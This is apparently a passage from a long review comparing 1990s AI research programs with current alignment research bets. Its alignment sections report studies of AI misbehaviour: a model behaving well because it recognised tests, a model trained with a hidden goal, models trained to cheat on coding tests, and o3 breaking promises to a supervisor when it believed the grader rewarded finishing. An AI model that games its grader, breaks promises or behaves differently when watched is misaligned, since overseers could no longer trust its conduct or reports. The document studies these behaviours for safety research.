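Agents told to be creative wrote a lot and neglected to eat. In the standard version, agents built on one another's texts, and the longest chain of descent averaged 175 artifacts. Early notes about meeting a neighbor led to proposals for sharing energy and eventually a detailed plan. When agents couldn't see existing artifacts, the chains stayed short, almost inevitably. But these populations lasted longer than those in the standard version, so any culture the artifacts supported did not clearly help the agents survive.

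*TerraLingua* goes too far in presenting these chains as evidence of open-ended cultural evolution. Claude models judged each artifact's novelty and ancestry. In the standard version, they rated only about 0.2 percent of artifacts as highly novel, and they compared each artifact only with earlier ones in the same run. The agents' language model had already learned from human writing what a manifesto or a shared log looks like, so an energy-sharing plan that is new to the grid is not new to the model. Tierra's parasites arose without such a source. The runs were also too short to show whether novelty would level off.

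In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved their agents out of the simulation. The six agents ran on models from several companies, and each had memories, Internet access and a budget that shrank with every call to the model. An agent died if its money ran out. The project takes up another concern of artificial life, how living things keep themselves going, but it did not test evolution because the agents did not reproduce.

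None of the agents earned enough to support itself before the initial $600 ran out, and the researchers then paid a basic income of $15 a day. About 12 weeks into the project, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents, the first income any of them had earned on its own. Masumori and colleagues observe that the agents solved assigned problems well but were much worse at finding the problems they needed to solve to survive.

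Masumori and colleagues also measured the share of messages that agents posted without a prompt from anyone. It rose steeply after late April, when the researchers removed an instruction against pursuing self-preservation and began describing the agents as artificial life. They acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous behavior from the effect of this description. The agents' outputs also became easier to tell apart over several weeks. Their different underlying models could explain some of the difference between agents, but not why it grew.

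### Verdicts by mechanism

| Mechanism | Verdict | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory and a repeated decision cycle | Held up | Documented in CoALA, unclear in many other agents |
| Committing to a plan and reconsidering it | Held up in a few systems | Documented for BDI |
| Recovery that depends on the kind of failure | Reinvented | None found |
| Saving the results of reasoning for reuse | Reinvented | None found for most systems |
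| Soar's impasse, substate and chunking as one sequence | Undecided | No reviewed agent has all of it |
| ACT-R's activation equations as a way to run an agent's memory | Undecided | Reviewed systems learn what to keep by other means |
| A limited workspace that broadcasts its contents | Reinvented in Claude, copied in some prototypes | Training produced the J-space without a designer |
| Populations, inheritance and selection | Held up | Documented, partly through the same researchers |
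| Self-copying programs from random code | Held up | Continues experiments from 1990 |
| Open-ended evolution | Undecided | Documented as a goal |

The "reinvented" verdicts are the least secure, because a single interview or early design document could change any of them to "lineage". Changing the undecided verdict on Soar's full sequence would require building the sequence into a current agent and comparing that agent with one that simply tries again.

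## Why some ideas lasted: rival explanations

Some ideas from the three programs survive in today's leading AI systems, while others remain untested or have fallen short. Five common explanations for this record are cheaper computing, suitable machines, shared tests, money and people, and the quality of the ideas themselves. All five sound convincing to someone who already knows the outcome. An explanation can help people choose projects only if they can use it before the outcome is known, so it matters what a careful researcher could have predicted from each in 1995.

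### General methods and cheap computing

The best-known explanation comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (where a program learns from rewards). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin". Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project lasts, far more computing power becomes available, and a program full of hand-built knowledge is often too complicated to benefit from it.

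Sutton describes a repeating pattern in which researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and a rival approach based on large-scale search or learning eventually overtakes theirs. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and they won. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision.

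Connectionism fits this explanation best. French recalls in *Reflections on Connectionist Modeling* that in 1956 four IBM researchers simulated 69 neurons on a machine that performed 12,000 operations per second. A Chinese supercomputer he cites from 2016 was almost eight trillion times as fast. With faster computers, researchers could build larger networks and train them for longer. TacAir-Soar would not have gained new tactics from a faster computer, because people had written its rules.

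Artificial life is a counterexample to Sutton's explanation. Evolution is a form of search and about as general as a method can be, yet Sims's successors achieved little more complexity than he did with far more computing power. Sutton could reply that their simulated worlds were too limited for evolution to produce more. That is probably right, but it means that a general method and plenty of computation are not enough.

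Some researchers would extend the lesson to evolution anyway. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) explains that Jeff Clune proposed in 2019 that AI systems should learn even their own architectures and learning algorithms. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which he later worked on, is a step in that direction, though it changes the tools around a language model and not the model itself.

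A researcher could have applied a version of Sutton's argument in 1995, because Moravec had been making a similar one since the 1970s. That researcher would have rightly doubted Cyc. There was also reason to doubt Soar, whose designers knew by 1990 that learned rules could take more time than they saved. But the argument would have supported evolution as strongly as neural networks, and Ray ranked evolution first. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports that Csaba Szepesvári, another reinforcement learning researcher, thinks the truly bitter lesson is that nobody can predict what will work.

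### The case for built-in structure

Rodney Brooks, who had built Cog, replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed convolutional networks, the standard networks for labeling images, to recognize an object anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need far more computation. People also choose the network's layout and label its training data, so in his view human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere. He wanted to compare methods by their total cost, including electricity. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

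Brooks is right that networks still have human designers, but this only slightly weakens Sutton's argument, since Sutton acknowledged that vision networks use convolution. A design choice like convolution helps with every photograph, whereas a statement in Cyc covers one fact. Brooks also said that increasingly expensive training was not a sustainable way to make progress. Much larger networks have since made much more progress, so his forecast has been wrong, at least for the first seven years.

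Better evidence for built-in structure comes from physics. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, describes a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. The design of some of these networks guarantees that rotating the atoms rotates the predicted forces in the same way. These networks kept their advantage as the scale increased, although Sutton had listed symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. But physicists know this symmetry exactly, whereas the designers of Soar and ACT-R had to guess at the structure of the mind.

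*Where Cognition Lives* (2026) uses a small but complete cognitive architecture to test, function by function, which functions emerge from training and which need explicit machinery. It rejects both the view that everything emerges and the view that every function needs its own module. The tasks are small puzzles, such as combining rearrangements of five objects, so the results may not carry over to large models.

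Another argument for cognitive architectures is that people can inspect and verify each module separately. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes this argument but concedes that experts have "painstakingly hand-engineered" most of these architectures to explain only a few phenomena. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) finds that they typically have more mechanisms for memory, learning and reasoning than architectures based on generative AI, and leaves open whether the newer designs are limited or merely immature. However, more mechanisms don't necessarily produce better results, and no cognitive architecture has come close to doing the mathematics that language models now do.

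Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's founders, gives a more persuasive defense. He thinks researchers who reach the limits of pure networks go back to adding structure, and he expects generative AI to revive interest in architectures (Rosenbloom, 2025, *In Search of Insight*). Agents built to the CoALA design support this view, since they surround a trained network with memories and a decision cycle that people designed. But Rosenbloom's own work also moved partly in Sutton's direction. In Sigma, his later architecture, he replaced Soar's chunking with gradient descent, the kind of gradual error correction that also trains neural networks. Lebiere (2025, *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures*) praises this move as an example of commitment to a problem rather than to one solution.

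### Machines that suited the idea

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example. By her account, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Training a network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide into many small jobs done at once. Graphics processors, developed for video games and films, were very good at this, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

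LISP and Prolog, the main languages of AI until the mid-1990s, also favored rules, because they handled logic well and made networks awkward to write. French programmed backpropagation in LISP as a student and remembers that it worked but "ran as slow as molasses".

Cognitive architectures are a counterexample to the hardware explanation. LISP suited them, and the ordinary processors they ran on became thousands of times faster, but they still fell behind. Artificial life also had some suitable hardware, since Sims used a parallel Connection Machine. Unsuitable hardware therefore better explains why neural networks succeeded so late than why they succeeded at all.

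In 1995 a researcher could have known that neural networks were running on the wrong machines, because connectionists had been asking for parallel hardware since the early 1980s, but not that people who played video games would end up paying for it. Researchers also had no way to tell a good idea on unsuitable hardware from a bad idea, and Hooker admits that it is still hard to test how an idea would have done on different hardware. Her modern example, the capsule network, may be a neglected breakthrough or just a poor design. It is designed to recognize images, and it runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that now dominate AI.

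*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) expects the problem to grow as companies build chips specifically for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### Shared tests

A shared test lets outsiders compare methods without relying on the inventors' opinions. DARPA's speech competition let them see how well statistical methods worked. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, did the same for deep networks, whose scores jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as researchers added layers.

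Cognitive architectures never had anything comparable, partly because their designers wanted breadth, which a test of one skill would miss. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) describe architectures as in some ways the opposite of expert systems, which are skilled at one narrow job. Newell listed criteria for a complete theory of the mind but gave little guidance on how to measure them. The 2025 comparison of cognitive and generative theories still relies on qualitative judgments, including one of architectural beauty.

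Artificial life shows that a shared test may not help an idea last. Artificial systems passed Bedau's 1998 test within a few years, and this mainly convinced people that they needed a better test. A theory can also last without a shared test. Global workspace theory was more than 25 years old when the Cogitate team tested it against a rival, and it has kept its supporters despite the mixed results.

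This explanation would have been easy to apply in 1995, since anyone could see which fields had competitions. Someone using it would have favored speech recognition with hidden Markov models, a good choice for more than a decade, but would have had little reason to choose one of the three programs over the others. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people are more likely to set up a competition once some method performs well enough to be worth measuring.

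### Money and people

Researchers left artificial life, but their departure may have been a symptom of the program's decline rather than its cause. Ray moved from Tierra to genomes, and *The death of artificial life* describes other researchers turning to practical uses of their methods or to different fields. It attributes the departures to slow progress.

Soar is a clear counterexample. Newell thought so highly of the project that he told Laird and Rosenbloom it was in the national interest for them to stay in Pittsburgh. Both left in 1984, Newell died in 1992, and the Carnegie Mellon group closed after a few years under a new leader. Military contracts paid for much of the work in the 1990s, but Rosenbloom did not enjoy it. He describes his basic research as "moribund" by the end and remembers playing solitaire on his computer for hours. He then left Soar for good. Laird kept working on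 Soar and hosted its 44th workshop in 2024.

Connectionism survived even larger losses. It was out of favor for about fifteen years after *Perceptrons*. According to French, interest fell again in the 2000s as researchers turned to Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, and recovered after 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues published an efficient way to train deep networks. Evidently, one stubborn person or a small group can keep an idea alive until conditions improve.

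In 1995, funding and staff numbers would have been poor guides to which ideas would last. Soar had more than a hundred researchers and a large new source of military funding, while neural networks were about to go out of fashion.

### New predictions or patches

Lakatos offered a way to judge a research program by its ideas. Schultheis explains in *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* that, in Lakatos's account, each program has a hard core of assumptions that its members will not give up and a protective belt of assumptions they can change. When a prediction fails, they change something in the belt. The program is progressing if the change lets it account for more than before and its new predictions come true. Lakatos called a program degenerating if its changes only explain away failures.

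The test works well on two theories of consciousness from the 1990s. O'Brien and Opie protected the core of their theory by giving up most of its testable consequences. The workspace theory kept producing predictions that could fail, and some did. Much of this difference was already visible in 1999, when O'Brien and Opie's article appeared with its critics' replies.

In 1995, *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* called Soar an impressive body of research with insecure foundations and concluded that it did not stand up to close testing as a unified theory. This was a fair warning about Newell's largest claim, which is still undecided, but it poorly predicted how Soar would fare as a way of building agents.

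Soar's early designers wanted one long-term memory and one way of learning. They found a way to store facts through chunking, but Soar had to interrupt its other work to do it. Rosenbloom wanted to keep the design simple and felt he had reached a dead end, while Laird later added separate memories for facts and experiences. Whether Laird gave up the original research program or improved it depends on whether the single memory is counted as part of the hard core or the belt.

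ACT-R raises a different problem. Schultheis counts about 50 adjustable parameters in it, with recommended settings for only a few. He also used its rules and memory to build a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. He concludes that the architecture does little to limit which models people can build in it. This is a reasonable worry, but a system that can compute anything can't necessarily do it in any given amount of time, and many of ACT-R's best predictions are about how long tasks take.

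Lakatos's test works least well for connectionism. In a 1988 paper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks do not explain why thought is systematic, for example why anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In *A brief history of connectionism and its psychological implications*, Walker (1992) quotes their complaint that arguments that had "seemed conclusive" against connectionists decades earlier also applied to the new ones. Networks also had practical faults, and many of the remedies looked ad hoc. French recalls that networks often needed thousands of repetitions, and that learning a second set of patterns could erase the first.

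Some critics still see them that way. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the fixes "auxiliary hypotheses", Lakatos's term for what goes into the protective belt, and cites networks' difficulty with ARC, a set of visual puzzles about abstract rules. That example was already dated, because OpenAI's o3 model had scored over 75 percent on the original version in December 2024. A strict follower of Lakatos in 1995 might well have given up on the program that later succeeded most. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating program could recover, but he set no time limit, which makes his test less useful to someone who has to decide now whether to abandon one.

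### How easily eight cases can mislead

This history has too few cases to confirm even an explanation that fitted all of them. Suppose four research efforts that held up all met some criterion, and four that did not hold up all lacked it. Eight cases would still be too few to show that the criterion explains the difference. None of the five explanations sorts the real cases this well.

There are 70 ways to choose four efforts out of eight:

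8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

A criterion unrelated to success that applied to four of the efforts would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking out exactly the four successes. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.014, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. But if the researcher tried five criteria and reported the best one, the chance that at least one would sort the efforts perfectly could be as high as 5/70, or about 0.07, which is above the cutoff.

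Judgment calls weaken the result further. Suppose it is unclear whether one of the successes and one of the failures meet the criterion. A researcher who knows the outcomes will be tempted to code both so that they fit. Then only the other six efforts provide evidence, and chance alone would sort six efforts perfectly in 1 of 20 cases. With five criteria, the upper bound on the probability that at least one sorts them perfectly by chance rises to 0.25.

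The problem is worse if the researcher decides which cases are unclear after seeing which ones don't fit. In 16 of the 70 arrangements, exactly one success and one failure are in the wrong place, and recoding those two produces a perfect result. Including the one arrangement that already fits perfectly, a useless criterion then has a 17 in 70 chance of appearing to work. If the researcher tries five unrelated criteria, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 75 percent.

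The same program can often be judged in different ways. Sutton counts Deep Blue's victory at chess as a win for search. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) objects that people designed the formula Deep Blue used to judge positions, and that grandmasters supplied its opening moves. Both descriptions are accurate, so Deep Blue can support either side. Similarly, Soar has succeeded as a way of building agents, but its standing as a theory of the mind is undecided.

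The eight cases are not independent, either, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones would. Soar and ACT-R were both developed at Carnegie Mellon, and Rosenbloom points out that he, Laird and Lebiere all earned their doctorates there.

### Which explanations the cases favor

Sutton's explanation fits the cases best, provided it is limited to building capable machines. Trained networks overtook hand-written rules in several areas, and the argument was available early enough to be useful. Hooker's explanation adds a plausible reason for the long delay. Money and people explain the least, since Soar and connectionism both survived heavy losses.

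This preference is weak because only one of the three programs grew into the leading approach to AI, and it had cheaper computing, suitable chips and shared tests at about the same time. A single success can't show which of these mattered most. Artificial life might have made it possible to separate their effects, but its main goal is still unmet and researchers disagree about why.

Sutton's argument also has little to do with whether a theory of the mind is true. ACT-R's equation for forgetting is still useful because it fits how people forget, and more computing power would not improve the fit. Lakatos's question about new predictions is the better guide for theories like that, though it would have been a bad way to choose a technology in 1995.

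## Judging alignment research bets by the same tests

Alignment research covers today's AI systems and the far more capable ones that may follow. Some researchers train models to be honest, some search models for hidden faults, some study what happens inside them, and some work out in theory what properties a trustworthy agent would need. Choosing among these projects is harder than choosing among the 1990s programs was.

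The most important feedback comes late, because researchers can't fully test a method for controlling superhuman systems until such systems exist. Current AI systems also change quickly, so a technique that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. And if people permanently lost control of AI, nobody could revise the theory and try again, as researchers could after a wrong model of the Stroop task.

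Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how people can check it. Sometimes they can watch a number go up, such as a program's speed. In ordinary science, experiments settle most questions eventually. In conceptual research, people mainly check an argument by thinking hard about it, which he considers a weaker method. He thinks much alignment research is ordinary science but some is conceptual, and that experts disagree even about which existing work is good.

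The three bets below range from almost purely conceptual to mostly experimental. Much of the evidence comes from researchers' own retrospectives, which are best read as case reports. The researchers know what they originally hoped for, but they also have reputations and funding to protect.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents. Researchers ask, for example, how an agent should reason about itself, or about another agent whose code it can read.

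One well-known result concerns two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. This looks hopelessly circular, since each seems to be waiting for the other. But let C mean "both programs cooperate" and □C mean "there is a proof of C". The programs' rules guarantee that

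□C → C,

because a proof that both cooperate includes a proof about each. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any standard formal system that can prove □C → C can also prove C. Given enough time, both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

The result is precise and surprising. But a language model doesn't choose its words by proving theorems about the person it is talking to, so the theorem is little help in predicting how the model will behave.

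The main center for this research was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations a main focus in 2013, hoping that a theory of agents would show how to build a powerful system safely. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research that involved more engineering. By December 2020 its leaders had concluded that the new research had "largely failed".

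In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its leaders had seen little technical progress anywhere, including at MIRI, and some of them found recent language models more impressive than they had expected. In a fall 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match people in all areas, and the median estimate was nine years away. By the end of 2024, MIRI considered a catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended research on the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024).

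MIRI's judgment concerns timing, and the mathematics could be sound even if MIRI is right that it will come too late. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the decision in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was where MIRI had most to offer in the longer term. A reader replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many with similar assumptions, and that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did for Newton, Darwin and Einstein. So few attempts provide only weak evidence that the problem is too hard. But Newton, Darwin and Einstein are famous because they succeeded, so their examples don't show how often such attempts work.

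A MIRI employee, speaking personally, gave a more favorable verdict in the discussion of the organization's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). The employee called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. It is sensible to judge a bet by its odds at the time. The employee thought MIRI's private estimates of success had been fairly accurate, but outsiders can't check that without a list of them.

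A critic in the same discussion asked why MIRI's argument had hardly changed when the most capable systems turned out to be neural networks, which Yudkowsky had long doubted. The employee answered that the type of system was never central, since any sufficiently powerful one would be hard to align. In Lakatos's terms, this puts the type of system in the protective belt, which is legitimate. But the employee also counted deception and cheating by current models as support for MIRI's predictions. If the behavior of current models can support the argument, good behavior should be able to count against it, and MIRI would strengthen its case by specifying what good behavior it would accept as counterevidence.

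### Reverse-engineering neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand a neural network from its internal workings. Its most ambitious aim is to explain the whole network, as an engineer might work out a machine's design by taking it apart.

Nanda recalled his early hopes in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025. He had trained a small model to do modular addition, the arithmetic used for hours on a clock, and found by studying its connection strengths that it had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. It seemed possible that researchers could understand everything important in a large model too. He thought the attempt would probably fail but was worth making.

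A major obstacle is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has units, so a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers tried to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns a long list of directions in a model's activity and rebuilds each activity pattern x from a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σ f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>.

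Here d<sub>i</sub> is a direction, f<sub>i</sub> is how strongly it is present (never less than zero), and b is a constant. A common version learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>.

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt pattern is from the original. The sum penalizes the use of many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hoped each direction would stand for one idea a person could name.

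Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on this method and reduced the error for a given number of active directions. In December 2025 it announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now thought it would have progressed much faster with a different measure of success, because nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial error meant. It had learned more from tasks with a clear result. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these directions would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false.

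Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. In one exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded. According to Nanda, one team with a sparse autoencoder won so easily that its New York member finished before colleagues on the West Coast had started work.

Full reverse-engineering still seemed far off to the team. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so it is hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models also now reason in long chains and use tools, which makes their behavior much more complicated.

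The team therefore recommends choosing a practical goal, finding a task on current models that tracks progress toward it, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior in the usual tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing them. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction representing "this is a test", then subtracted that direction from its activity. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of investment, did no better than this one pair of prompts.

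The example and the J-space experiments show that partial understanding can be useful, but it is less clear what the 8 percent measures. The team acknowledges that subtracting a direction might itself cause bad behavior, so an experimenter has to rule out side effects.

Leo Gao defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal view from an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. He compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and future AI may differ greatly from current models. Gao also thinks the ambitious work has good measures of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His group can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about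 six channels and neurons. To check that the circuit is enough, the group replaces the activity of everything outside it with average values.

This is real progress, but Gao's group trained new models designed to be easy to understand, and he concedes that the method itself can't scale to the largest models. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. One commenter doubted that the goal is attainable even in principle, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter still wanted the field to pursue such work alongside other approaches, because it is more likely to apply to very different future systems.

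Other critics objected to the new measures of success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods at practical tasks, only work that scores well will survive, at the expense of understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks how the practical work adds up to a solution, and contrasts it with full understanding, which might provide guarantees about a model's honesty. By contrast, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argues that the field lacks good evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and that it should judge findings by whether they help people make decisions.

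Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect anything else to either. He says he has gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

### Reward seeking

Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each answer and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model act the same.

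Reward seeking is narrower than specification gaming because it requires a model to represent its grader and act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The Avida organisms that got past Ofria's replication test gamed a specification without any representation that they were being tested.

In 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization* described how a trained system might have a goal of its own and behave well in training to protect that goal. Papers from 2022 and 2023 argued that trying to please the grader would be natural for a model to learn, because it earns a high score under almost any grading scheme. But in 2022 Alexander Turner pointed out that a system can behave in ways that earn reward without having any concept of reward, so a model would not necessarily learn to try to please the grader.

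In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behavior changes too. Because models often recognize a belief stated in the prompt as a test, the researchers instead trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. These described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behave.

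Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave misleading results, because a model could infer that users wanted the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure is

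Δ = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the one trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favor the grader increased from early to late in the run. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either against an invented European law. This difference is the best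 evidence in the study, because a general change in how the model absorbed documents should have affected these comparisons too.

The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task:

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
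|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 for the early model to 4.2 for the late one. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's by nearly 70. The late model broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. It is somewhat reassuring that its behavior can improve this easily, but the improvement depended on what the model believed the grader rewarded.

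An independent check used models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short coding tasks, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

All the evidence about change during training comes from a single run. Most of the tasks were short, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result in a new model could be due to either the model or the documents. A more capable model might also detect that someone had altered its beliefs.

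### Scores for the three bets

| Claim, method or concept | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A theory of idealized agents will show how to align advanced AI in time | Undecided | A theorem that correctly predicts how a trained model behaves before anyone tests it |
| MIRI's research push of 2017 | Abandoned | Published results that other researchers can use |
| Researchers can fully understand a large network | Undecided | Success on the strictest tests, first with a small language model |
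| Sparse autoencoders make more robust classifiers | Refuted in most tests | Consistent wins over simple classifiers on unfamiliar data |
| Sparse autoencoders reveal unexpected things in models | Held up | Simpler methods that find the same things as often |
| Reinforcement learning can increase reward seeking | Held up in one run | Other developers' runs that show no increase |
| Instilling opposite beliefs measures reward seeking | Undecided | Successful predictions of behavior in models that the method's inventors did not test |

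"Abandoned" is the least certain of these verdicts. MIRI's leaders tried the 2017 research before they lost hope in it, but MIRI kept much of its work private, so outsiders can't tell whether any particular idea failed a test.

### How far the parallel goes

In alignment, as in the 1990s programs, researchers can keep using a concept without the methods that produced it. Some agents with no production rules still use Soar's decision cycle. Højmark and colleagues take from *Risks from Learned Optimization* the distinction between wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote that paper, worked on agent foundations at MIRI. Højmark's team uses the concept he helped develop but proves no theorems about idealized agents.

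Researchers also cannot fully explore some ideas until suitable systems exist. Sims knew about specification gaming in 1994, but nobody could study a system's beliefs about its grader until systems had such beliefs. Baars published his workspace theory in 1988, but researchers could not test it by swapping one concept for another inside a working system until language models existed.

Alignment researchers may have less time than earlier research programs did. The wait was 38 years for the workspace theory, and neural networks were out of favor for about fifteen years after *Perceptrons*. By the median forecast in MIRI's poll, alignment researchers have until about 2032. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values results within two to five. If these forecasts are roughly right, even a good idea that takes as long as connectionism did will arrive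 too late.

The older programs could also succeed at something they hadn't set out to do. Soar has not unified psychology, but it flew simulated aircraft, and ACT-R's production rules were used in algebra lessons. An alignment method, however, has to help with one particular problem. If sparse autoencoders proved excellent for studying proteins but useless for detecting deception, the alignment bet would have failed. The share of 1990s ideas that proved useful for something is therefore too optimistic a guide to how many alignment bets will succeed.

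The biggest difference from the 1990s is that AI now does research. A neglected idea then needed a stubborn person like Laird to keep working on it, but a team of AI agents may soon be able to revive one in weeks. Nanda's team already has agents carry out some of its interpretability investigations. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and he hopes this would then help with the conceptual parts.

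This could help agent foundations more than its recent history suggests, because AI systems have become very good at proving theorems. But a proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions describe a real AI system, which has always been the harder question for this field.

Automating alignment research also makes the study of reward seeking more urgent. A model that tries to please its grader could produce research that is wrong but convincing to the people evaluating it, even without a hidden plan against them. Carlsmith also worries about deliberate sabotage and the shortage of good examples and expert judges in such a young field.

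### A varied portfolio or measurable progress

Nobody knows which approach will work, so it seems sensible to try many. But ten projects that share an assumption offer less protection than they appear to. Suppose each of ten independent projects has a 5 percent chance of solving some problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40 percent.

Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that each then has a 10 percent chance of success. Each project still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

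0.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 33 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the reader who replied to MIRI wanted more people with different starting assumptions, not just more people. Practical methods may also share a weakness. One commenter on Gao's article pointed out that many of them find a warning signal inside a model and then train or select against it, which in effect favors models that hide the signal. If that happened, many apparently separate projects could fail together.

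The case for concentrating on what is measurable now is that researchers easily fool themselves. Nanda's team spent months improving its sparse autoencoders without learning much about whether they were useful. The team also doubts that long-term research makes good progress without shorter steps. It accepts that any measure can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could pass every test and still miss a careful liar.

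Much of the disagreement is about how closely the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. If they work much like current language models, experiments on current models are the best preparation. A deep theory may carry over better to systems that work very differently, though nobody can be sure which theory would. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each get something important right and each miss something.

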